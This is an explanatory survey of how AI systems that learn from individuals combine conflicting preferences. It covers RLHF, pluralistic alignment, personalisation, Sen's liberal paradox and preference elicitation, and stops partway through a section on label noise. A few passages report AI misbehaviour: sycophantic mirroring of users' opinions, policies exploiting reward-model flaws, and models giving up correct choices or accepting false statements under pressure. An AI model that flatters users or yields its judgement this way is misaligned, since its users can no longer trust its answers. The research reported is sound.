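# Combining conflicting personal values in AI systems that learn from individuals

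## The task, the basic terms and one running example

Many AI systems learn their goals from the people who use them. A social network's recommender system ranks posts by what a user clicked before. Chatbot developers train their models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. A heating controller can learn a household's habits from the settings its members choose. In each case, the system estimates from evidence what a good result would be, without anyone specifying it beforehand. This estimate becomes the system's objective, the standard it uses to choose actions. The objective is personal when the evidence concerns one particular person. Researchers call this process value learning and count it as part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, or in ways that are good for them.

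An entry on the forum LessWrong credits Daniel Dewey with proposing in 2011 that a machine be given a pool of candidate utility functions instead of a single one. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The machine uses its interactions so far to assign each candidate a probability, then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose it has watched someone adjust the heating and assigns equal probability to "likes it cool" and "likes it warm". Now suppose instead that two people live there, one of each kind, and the machine gives them equal weight. The calculation and the resulting action are the same, but the machine already knows what each person likes and is using the average to settle a dispute between them. Much of the trouble in this field arises because it is easy to mistake the second situation for the first.

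### A thermostat for five people

The running example is a house with five residents and one assistant that sets the shared evening temperature to 17, 20 or 23 degrees. Each number in the table is a utility, which measures how good a setting is for one resident.

| | 17 °C | 20 °C | 23 °C | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, each | 10 | 4 | 0 | 17, 20, 23 |
| Two people, each | 2 | 4 | 3 | 20, 23, 17 |

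All five put 20 above 23, so there is little reason to choose 23. The conflict is over 17 and 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a set of rankings conflict-free when no two of them order any pair of options in opposite ways. Such rankings are easy to combine by putting one option above another if any ranking does. The entry lists five common responses to rankings that do conflict: converting everything to a single unit and adding, treating opposed preferences as a tie, going with the majority, weighing the considerations by intuition, or getting somebody to change their mind. None of these responses is plausible in every application.

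The assistant also cannot abstain. If it leaves the heating alone, the room's temperature will still suit some residents better than others.

### Three places where evidence conflicts

The five residents disagree with one another, but a single person can also have conflicting preferences. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, describes a social media user who at first wants entertainment and later wants to protect their mental health by scrolling less. A recommender system that served the earlier wish well now serves the person badly. Preferences can also conflict at the same time. A resident may rank the settings one way for comfort and another way for cost, and has to combine the two rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1986 result by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining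 such rankings satisfies four seemingly plausible conditions and also always delivers a complete, consistent ranking, so one person can face the same kind of difficulty as a committee.

Signals about one person can also conflict. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that people may click a link that neither benefits them nor reflects what they care about. People's stated reasons can also conflict with their choices. McKinlay and colleagues describe an experiment in which Siebert and others estimated how people ranked their values. Adding people's choices to their stated reasons improved the estimates only a little. McKinlay and colleagues suspect a gap between the values that drive choices and the values people report. That may be right, but the gain would also be small if the choices merely repeated what the reasons had already revealed.

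The three conflicts need different remedies. When two signals about one person disagree, one of them may be misleading, and better evidence can show which. Better evidence about the five residents would only make their disagreement clearer. When a person's wishes change, somebody has to decide which wishes count, and measurement alone cannot settle that. Yet in a log of comparisons without names, dates or circumstances, all three conflicts look the same, because each appears as one pair of options with opposite answers. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a preference but is missing from the data.

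### Preference, value, utility and welfare

A preference is one person's ranking of one option over another, and may include how strongly they prefer it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a "thin" concept because it leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Those reasons come from values, the more general things a person cares about, such as comfort, thrift or fairness. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes the two by noting that preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options. A resident who wants the heating at 17 degrees to save money would drop that preference on learning that the landlord pays for it, but would still value thrift.

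A system that knows only the preference cannot predict what the resident will want after the landlord's announcement. But it is hard to infer values from choices. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) gives the example of someone who has just installed solar panels and may have done so for sustainability, economic efficiency, both or neither.

A value system is a person's values together with the importance they give to each. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a simple one as 2x + y, where x and y measure how well an option serves two values and the first value counts twice as much as the second. Suppose option A scores 3 on x and 1 on y, and option B scores 1 on x and 4 on y. Under this value system, A ranks higher, with a total of 7 against 6. For a person who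 weights both values equally, B ranks higher, with 5 against 4. Two people can therefore hold the same values and agree on every fact about the options, yet rank them in opposite orders.

Utility is a number for how good an option is for one person. In its weakest use, the number records only order, so 10, 4 and 0 carry the same information as 3, 2 and 1. In a stronger, "cardinal" use, the sizes of the gaps also matter, and the usual way to measure them is to offer people gambles. For each of the three residents who like a cool room, the table implies that 20 degrees for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of 17 and a 60% chance of 23, since 0.4 × 10 equals 4. These numbers don't measure how much pleasure anyone feels, and we can't yet assume that one person's 10 and another's 4 are on the same scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that using a utility function means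 assuming a person can always trade one value against another. Someone choosing between a free country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedoms may find neither better, yet not regard them as equal.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three accounts of it: material conditions, the satisfaction of preferences, and states of mind such as happiness. Only the second defines welfare in terms of preferences, and even then philosophers usually want to exclude misinformed or malicious ones. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives reasons to distinguish welfare from preference satisfaction: people sometimes prefer what harms them, they have preferences about how others should live, and they adapt to deprivation. For example, a tenant who grew up in cold houses may ask for 17 degrees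 because they have never thought to expect more.

Alignment research often blurs these terms. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 53% treated values as static. The 82% figure is more reliable than the 53% figure, because annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper equated values with preferences but only 51% of the time, barely better than chance, on whether it treated values as static. The researchers also drew their sample from papers that cite four landmark works, most of them about training on human preferences, so some lean towards preferences is unsurprising, but the substitution still looks common enough to matter.

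### From comparisons to scores

Most people find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write the ideal reply or to grade one out of a hundred. Developers therefore collect pairwise comparisons from raters, the people whose judgements train the system, and convert them into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 used it to estimate the "playing strengths" of competitors, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. If option A has score $r_A$ and option B has score $r_B$, the model sets the probability that a rater prefers A at

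$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. If the utilities in the table served as scores, the two residents who rank 20 first would each choose it over 23 about 73% of the time. The other three would each choose 17 over 20 about 99.8% of the time.

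The developer fits the formula by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters picked A over B three times in four, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability, and comparisons can't show how good an option is in absolute terms. For language models, the scores come from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Because the network learns from features of the text, it can score replies that no rater saw.

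The model forces all options into a single order, so no set of scores fits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't separate how strongly someone prefers an option from how consistently they choose it. A resident who only mildly prefers 20 to 23 but always picks it gets a bigger gap between those scores than a resident who cares a great deal but sometimes presses the wrong button.

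The formula allows raters to have different sets of scores. Standard practice pools everyone's comparisons, but *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each user's comparisons, which is a quite literal way to learn a personal objective.

### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known procedure for training a system on such scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good replies written by people. They next fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons. Then they adjust the language model's policy, its rule for choosing outputs, to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly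 on the comparisons.

In the last stage of RLHF the policy $\pi$ does not chase the score alone. Training maximises

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\times \text{distance between } \pi \text{ and } \pi_{\text{base}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the fine-tuned model from the first stage and the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old. Without that penalty the policy tends to drift into odd outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets the scores pull harder.

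*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform output. Under the optimal policy, each reply's probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reply's score, then rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose the base model produces two replies equally often and raters split 60 to 40 between them. The fitted gap between their scores is about 0.4. With β at 1, the trained model reproduces the 60–40 split, but with β at 10 it gives the more popular reply about 98% of the time.

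### Disagreement as noise

Whether that is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF, the standard method, assumes everyone's preferences reflect one true reward function, apart from noise. Halpern and colleagues add that this makes raters interchangeable. Under this assumption, a rater who disagrees with the others has made a mistake, which can be corrected by collecting more data.

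That is reasonable for some questions, such as which of two replies gets a date right. A 60–40 split there probably does mean that 40% of raters were careless or misinformed, and relying heavily on the majority gives better answers. In the thermostat example, however, three of the five residents prefer 17 and two prefer 20, so asking each of them once gives 60% for 17. Five people who all slightly prefer 17, but each choose 20 two times in five, would on average produce the same figure. A pooled model fits both households with the same gap between the two scores, although nobody in the first household has made a mistake.

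Pooling also discards how much an answer matters to the person who gave it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. One rater's dislike of bullet points and another's objection to a racist joke each enter the data as a single comparison.

### The stages of the work

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a three-step scheme to Liscio and colleagues: identify the values that matter in a society, estimate each member's value system, and aggregate the results. A working system needs more steps. Its designers first decide whose preferences count and which matters each person may settle alone. They gather evidence by asking people and observing them, and check whether the answers are stable across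 contexts and over time. They then model each individual from this evidence, usually a small amount per person, and decide whether the strength of one person's preferences can be compared with another's. Next, they choose an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one choice. This decision matters because some well-known rules would set the thermostat to 17 and others to 20. Standard training already applies such a rule, even if nobody chose it. Finally, the designers test whether people can manipulate the system and whether it harms those in the minority.

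## Deciding whose values count and what can stay personal

Before collecting evidence, designers have to decide whether the system will give one answer for everyone, one for each group or one for each person. Asking who bears the effects helps them decide. Music on headphones affects only the listener, so a recommender system can learn that listener's taste and ignore everyone else's. The thermostat affects five people at once, so the assistant has to combine their preferences. If a landlord asks a chatbot how to hide damp from a prospective tenant, the chatbot may predict exactly what the landlord wants, but the advice would harm the tenant, who has never given it feedback. Combining the preferences of all the chatbot's users wouldn't reliably protect the tenant either, because the tenant may not be one of them. Protecting outsiders requires a rule that applies whatever the user prefers.

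Some of the people an AI system affects can't speak for themselves. A forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), imagines a home robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The toddler and the grandparent live with the robot's choices as much as anyone, but may be unable to say what they want. The post leaves open whether an AI system should serve its buyer, its most frequent user or the people it affects most. One commenter proposed that the system obey the relevant human authority within the limits of international human rights law. Another replied that this law is so weakly enforced today that a machine rigidly following it would itself be a drastic change.

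Using one answer for a whole group makes sense when its members share a role or an institution. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) takes this approach to organisations and examines whether a language model adopts a given organisation's decision policy. In one of its domains, models with similar accuracy differed widely in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. Such models could agree on routine cases but disagree on an unusual one.

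Group averages can also mislead. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example in which two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50–50 split right, although it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. Dividing people into finer groups would expose the error, but the estimates would be less certain because each group would contain fewer people.

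### One compromise or several answers

The simplest way to handle disagreement is a single compromise. All five residents could get 20 degrees, which is nobody's worst setting, though three of them wouldn't get their favorite. The thermostat has to settle on one number, but a chatbot can give several answers to one person or different answers to different people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be "pluralistic", meaning able to represent a diverse set of values.

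An *Overton pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Such a model suits someone who wants advice on a contested question but will make the decision themselves. However, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they include too many, the model gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones. Users may also dislike the result, since people tend to prefer assertive answers, and a model that learns from their ratings would then learn to stop hedging.

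A *steerable* model faithfully adopts whichever perspective someone specifies, such as a religious tradition or a school of ethics. It can serve people whose views differ from the developer's, but somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow. Broad labels can also lead to stereotypes, since a model that answers "as a Catholic" may assume that all Catholics share the same opinion.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If the thermostat assistant matched the residents' first choices, it would pick 17 degrees on about three evenings in five and 20 on the others. This approach is useful when a language model simulates survey respondents, but it makes little sense in customer support, where callers with the same problem should get the same answer. Such a model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

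Standard training seems to move models away from this last kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared several language models' answers with human survey answers, before and after alignment training. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution. On questions about global issues, the distance between Google's Gemma 7B and American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, while American and Japanese respondents were 0.26 apart. The distance grew after training for every model they tested, except GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. These are old models answering multiple-choice questions, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. But the increase is consistent with how RLHF works, since it can turn a 60–40 split among raters into a model that gives nearly the same answer every time.

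Researchers have also begun to train models directly to give a range of views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with several community-specific models and used another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce the range by itself. There is less evidence on whether such a range includes minority views. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and a human population to measure it against. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those checked its coverage for a particular country or subgroup.

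### Personalisation within limits

Personalisation aligns a model with one individual, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as steerable pluralism, because the developer steers the model towards one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalisation from pluralism, since predicting one user's preferences doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their view is safer when judging evidence. A company could show that its chatbot predicts each subscriber's preferences very well without showing anything about people who don't subscribe.

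Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that personalisation could stop a few developers and raters from setting the values of a system that hundreds of millions of people use. But because a user might want a model that writes racist propaganda, Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits, in which no tier can override the one above it. The law comes first and rules out material such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each organisation sets its own policy, so one developer might allow far-right or far-left personas while another permits only centrist positions. Users control whatever remains, such as tone, reading level and what the system remembers about them.

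This arrangement resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they like unless they harm others. Kirk and colleagues think that Kant and Rawls could also support a right to personalisation, limited by respect for other people's dignity in Kant's case and by the stability of society in Rawls's.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), acknowledges two limitations. It offers no principle for deciding which restrictions belong in which tier, apart from placing illegal content in the first. Also, anyone with enough skill and computing power can remove the limits from an openly released model. Even when everyone complies, a restriction imposed by a model's supplier binds every application built on that model, so a few suppliers can decide how much users can personalise.

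### Whether personalisation narrows what people see

Kirk and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the range of information a person sees. This happens through a feedback loop. For example, a listener who rates jazz highly gets more jazz. People rate only what they hear, so the system collects more evidence about jazz and almost none about folk music, which the listener might have liked just as much. The same loop could occur in a chatbot with political opinions or medical beliefs.

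*Personalisation within bounds* describes several ways such loops can make behaviour more uniform. Users may become more like their own past selves, more like other users whom the system treats as similar, or more like the system's default style. If people converge only with those who already resemble them, groups drift apart, which is the polarisation that Kirk and colleagues fear, whereas convergence on the default makes everyone more alike.

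Most of the evidence they cite comes from social media and recommender systems. The closest findings on language models concern sycophancy, the tendency to echo a user's opinions. Nakano and others found that WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web, mostly accepted the assumptions in a question. Perez and others found that larger models trained with RLHF tended to mirror a user's opinions. Neither team studied a model that had learned one user's preferences over time, so sycophancy doesn't depend on personalisation. A stored profile of someone's opinions would give a sycophantic model more to echo, but neither team showed that sycophancy narrowed users' views.

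A shared model can also narrow what people see. When Nakano and others asked WebGPT what a wedding looks like, it favoured Western and American customs. A personalised model might give a user in Lagos or Jakarta a more useful answer, and people in different countries would then see different answers. Kirk and colleagues also point out that developers can personalise a model to show someone several viewpoints. The claim that personalisation narrows what people see is therefore plausible, but it rests largely on analogy. A direct test would give some people a personalised chatbot and others a shared one, then compare the range of views each group met over several months.

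### A separate world for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes an extreme form of personalisation. He divides value alignment into three problems: learning each person's values, merging them, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks merging them is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes skipping that step. Instead, a superintelligent AI would give each person a simulated universe, indistinguishable from the physical world, and keep adjusting it to that person's values.

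The proposal assumes that the first problem, learning what a person values, is already solved. That is a large assumption, since one person's wishes can conflict and change.

Giving each person a simulated universe also leaves some conflicts unresolved. The simulations need energy and hardware, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that the AI in charge of the physical world would have to allocate them. If two people both want larger universes, the AI needs a rule for dividing these resources, so it still has to aggregate conflicting preferences. He also expects some people to want to stop others from living as they choose, and perhaps to sabotage their universes.

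Yampolskiy's proposal for personal simulated universes works best for people who care only about their own experience. Many people's strongest preferences concern other real people. A parent, for example, may want to live with their actual child rather than a convincing imitation. Yampolskiy would let people share a universe and leave it through a "divorce" option, but he accepts that a shared universe would suit each of them less well. He also suggests making users forget that they live in a simulation, to spare them the distress of thinking nothing around them is real. Someone who values knowing the truth would have reason to refuse. If the simulated inhabitants were conscious, their preferences would count too, and the problem of combining conflicting values would recur within each universe.

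### Sen's liberal paradox

Preferences about other people's lives cause trouble even without simulated worlds. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that a rule for combining preferences can't always respect both private choice and unanimous agreement. The theorem concerns any rule that compares options in pairs and always leaves at least one option that no other beats. Sen asks three things of it:

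- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher. This is the Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have a private matter, meaning a pair of options between which their own preference decides. Sen calls this condition minimal liberalism.

No rule can meet all three. Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, known as Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and would rather read it than see it go to waste. Their rankings, best first, are:

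| Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether they read the book. Prude prefers "nobody" to "Prude reads it", so the rule must rank "nobody" higher. Lewd prefers "Lewd reads it" to "nobody", so the rule must rank "Lewd reads it" higher. Respecting both rights therefore leads to Lewd reading the book. But both people prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto principle requires the rule to rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". Every option now ranks below another, so none is best.

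The example depends on meddlesome preferences, but shared costs can produce the same conflict. Suppose two residents, Ann and Ben, each control the radiator in their own bedroom. Heating a bedroom for an evening is worth £3 to its occupant and adds £4 to a bill they split equally. The table shows each resident's net benefit in pounds, with Ann's first.

| | Ben's room cool | Ben's room warm |
|---|---|---|
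| **Ann's room cool** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Ann's room warm** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Ann and Ben are each £1 better off with a warm room, whatever the other does. If an assistant gives each of them what they want in their own room, both rooms are warm and each person is £1 worse off than if both rooms were cool. An easy remedy is to charge each person for their own heating. A warm room would then cost its occupant £4 for £3 of comfort, so both would choose a cool one. But separate bills wouldn't help with the book, because Prude objects to Lewd reading it at all.

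Another solution is to let people waive their rights. In lecture slides on the theorem, Geist (2009) credits this idea to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Prude can see that insisting on not reading the book leads to Lewd reading it, which Prude likes least. Waiving the right gives Prude the second-best outcome and Lewd the best. An assistant could broker such deals, provided people understand what they are giving up and can refuse.

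A third response, proposed by Hillinger and Lapham, is to protect private choices only when they don't affect anyone else's welfare. Sen replied in 1971 that this makes liberty meaningless, because people would be free only as long as nobody objected. If Prude's distress counts as an effect on welfare, for example, Lewd has no right to read the book. The same objection applies to the test of who bears the effects. That test protects private choices only if designers separate harm from mere disapproval, which is a moral judgement.

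The remaining option is to disregard unanimous preferences when they rest on meddling. But as Geist notes, Prude may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading the book, which is a concern about harm rather than a wish to interfere. A ranking doesn't show which motive is behind it, and neither does a rating. When a rater marks down an erotic story that another adult requested, they may foresee some harm or may simply dislike the idea of anyone reading it. A developer who trains on that comparison gives the rater a say in the other adult's private choice. Designers therefore can't guarantee both that private matters are left to each person and that the system does whatever everyone prefers, and they have to decide in advance which takes priority.

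### What to combine

All of this starts from people's preferences, and several philosophers dispute that starting point. Gabriel distinguishes several possible targets for alignment, including instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices suggest they want), ideal preferences, interests and values. A resident who says "turn the heating up" has given an instruction, but may intend to stop shivering, which closing a window would also achieve. An ideal preference, also called an informed preference, is what the resident would choose after learning what the heating costs and thinking it over.

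Relying on informed preferences corrects for ignorance, but nobody can observe those preferences directly. The assistant has to guess what the resident would want with better information, and acting on that guess can mean overruling what the resident says. If it guesses badly, the resident gets neither the setting they asked for nor the one they would have chosen if better informed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. On this view, a tutoring system shouldn't write a student's essay, even if the student and most raters would like it to, because that isn't a tutor's job. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives an example from healthcare. Nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors focus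 more on diagnosis and treatment. A system that averaged their preferences could miss those differences, although both professions accept the same basic principles of medical ethics.

Others focus on the procedure that produces the standards. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, propose aligning AI with whatever principles come out of a fair process. They reject two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". In a talk on the paper at the University of Oxford, Gabriel called both incomplete because they give too little guidance when several parties are involved. He also argued that developers owe a justification to the people an AI system affects, who may hold very different beliefs about value. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that existing methods don't supply that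 justification. They say crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on a written "constitution" all lack political legitimacy on questions where people reasonably disagree.

Defenders of preferences can reasonably reply that negotiators have preferences too, and when they can't agree they need a vote or some other rule to combine them. If people must endorse the principles on reflection, their informed preferences still decide the outcome. If preferences don't settle the matter, someone else must decide, and that person's values would then prevail. Fair processes also require substantial resources. Li warns that participatory methods could deepen existing inequalities, since the quality of the result depends on whether a community has the institutions to take part.

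Principles don't remove the need for judgement in particular cases either. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of preference-labelling data, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either reply. The rater then has to decide how to interpret and rank the principles, so the labels still reflect individual judgement.

The reply weakens the claim that alignment can do without preferences, but it doesn't justify pooling ratings of individual responses. People can have preferences about rules as well as outcomes, and the two can conflict. A landlord who would like help hiding damp today might still vote for a rule against such advice, knowing they may be a tenant one day. A system that picks a playlist can probably rely on the listener's own choices. When advice can harm someone outside the conversation, the case is stronger for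 asking people which rules they would accept before asking which response they like.

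## Collecting stated preferences and checking that they are real

A resident who must choose between 17 and 20 degrees will usually name one, whether they have a strong preference, a weak one or none. The recorded answer looks the same in each case, so designers need to think about how they ask and then check what the answers mean. This applies to questions about both general rules and single replies.

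### What each way of asking reveals and costs

The two most common formats are ratings, which score one option at a time, and pairwise choices. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) compares them. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings take little effort to collect and show roughly how good an option is, but they separate close options poorly, and one person's thumbs-up may mean "excellent" while another's means "acceptable". A pairwise choice has a clearer meaning, but it shows only which of two options is preferred, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Three temperature settings make three pairs, while a hundred chatbot replies make 4,950, many of them between two bad replies. Goldberger and Rudi therefore start with ratings to find the promising options, then shift towards comparisons to rank them. In simulations, their method beat the existing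 alternatives.

A ranking yields several comparisons at once. A resident who orders the settings 17, 20 and 23 has answered three pairwise questions, although the order doesn't show how large the gaps are. Some developers ask raters how much better one reply is than another, on a scale of five or eight steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that developers commonly reduce these answers to "A" or "B" before training the reward model, so the raters' extra work goes unused. With sliders, people give exact numbers. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) reports a user study in which a slider-based method led to better results than pairwise choices, but participants found it more demanding.

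Careful answers take time in any format. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers rated the two charts in each pair separately and then chose between them. They spent about 148 seconds on each pair, or roughly an hour for all 24 pairs.

The format of the question can also change the answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for the same chatbot replies. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the order implied by people's ratings differed from their direct choice. This includes cases where the two replies had tied ratings but people chose one over the other, so outright reversals were less common. Still, people seemed to use different criteria in each format. They gave denser replies higher ratings, but put more weight on accuracy when they saw two replies side by side.

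The feedback format also affects how well a finished system appears to perform. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, using feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. They used each model to pick the best of several replies, then asked people to judge the results. When people judged by pairwise choice, the system trained on choices led the unaligned model by 11.2 points, and the system trained on ratings led it by 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the leads were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who uses one format for both training and testing may therefore mistake a match between formats for a better system.

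### Working out a preference in conversation

All these formats assume that people already know what they want. Someone who has never thought about how a robot should show respect may have to work it out while answering. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system built for this situation, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment.

In the first study, 21 people watched a blue agent collect apples and rubbish on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. They were asked to teach the system what "respectful" behaviour meant to them.

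1. The system sorts recorded behaviour into clusters and shows one typical example from each. The person says whether the agent was respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others they might consider. The person responds, and if their definition has changed, they go back to the examples.
3. The language model then judges new examples and asks about the one it is least sure of. Its uncertainty is $1-|p-q|$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02.

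The whole conversation then goes into the language model's prompt, and the model acts as that person's reward model. Blair and colleagues tested it on scenes that each participant labelled afterwards. It scored 68%, where guessing would score 50%. A version without the reflective exchange scored 59%, as did a small neural network trained on 30 labels from one person. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average, slightly longer than labelling 50 scenes.

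The pooled network probably failed because people meant different things by respect. Some cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others thought it could fairly enter a neighbour's if the neighbour had trespassed first. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), a longer report on the same experiments, lists the 12 features that participants used between them. Only one pair of people used the same set.

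The second study gave nine people dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Dialogue again improved accuracy, from 53% to 65%, but ordinary networks trained on 30 labels per person did better, reaching 79% with individual models and 77% with a pooled one. These participants agreed with one another more than those in the first study, and the networks were given a list of the relevant facts. Dialogue therefore looks most useful when people differ widely and each can supply only a few examples.

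Some of the nine-point gain that Blair and colleagues measured may have come from the dialogue changing participants' views, which the system then predicted well. Participants labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, and several said the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. The version without reflection had to predict these later labels from what participants had said before they reflected.

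### Choice blindness

People may also fail to notice when someone attributes the wrong choice to them, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiments, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected.

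In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment using the kind of task RLHF raters do. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. On some trials, they then had to justify their choice while seeing only the chosen reply. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, this person praised its "specific and accurate information".

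In 69 of the 200 justifications, the reasons fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, so part of the first judgement had survived. Another 42 fitted the swapped reply, 71 were too vague to fit either, and 18 pointed out the swap. The 91% that didn't point out the swap therefore don't show that the choices were meaningless. People may also have trusted the page without checking it, since they could no longer see both replies. Real annotation platforms record the original choice without swapping it, and that choice could be sound. The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on people's later explanations than against relying on their choices, because a fifth of the explanations described merits of a reply the person had turned down.

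Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu told 15 models, none of them recent, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false statement while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first choose without giving reasoning, some accepted the false statements much more often. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of them to accepting 51.7%. Under open pressure to reconsider, the median model gave up its choice 91% of the time.

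### How wrong labels escape notice

Wu then measured how wrong labels affect reward models. He took about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset, swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. He tracked the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies in a separate, unaltered test set. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

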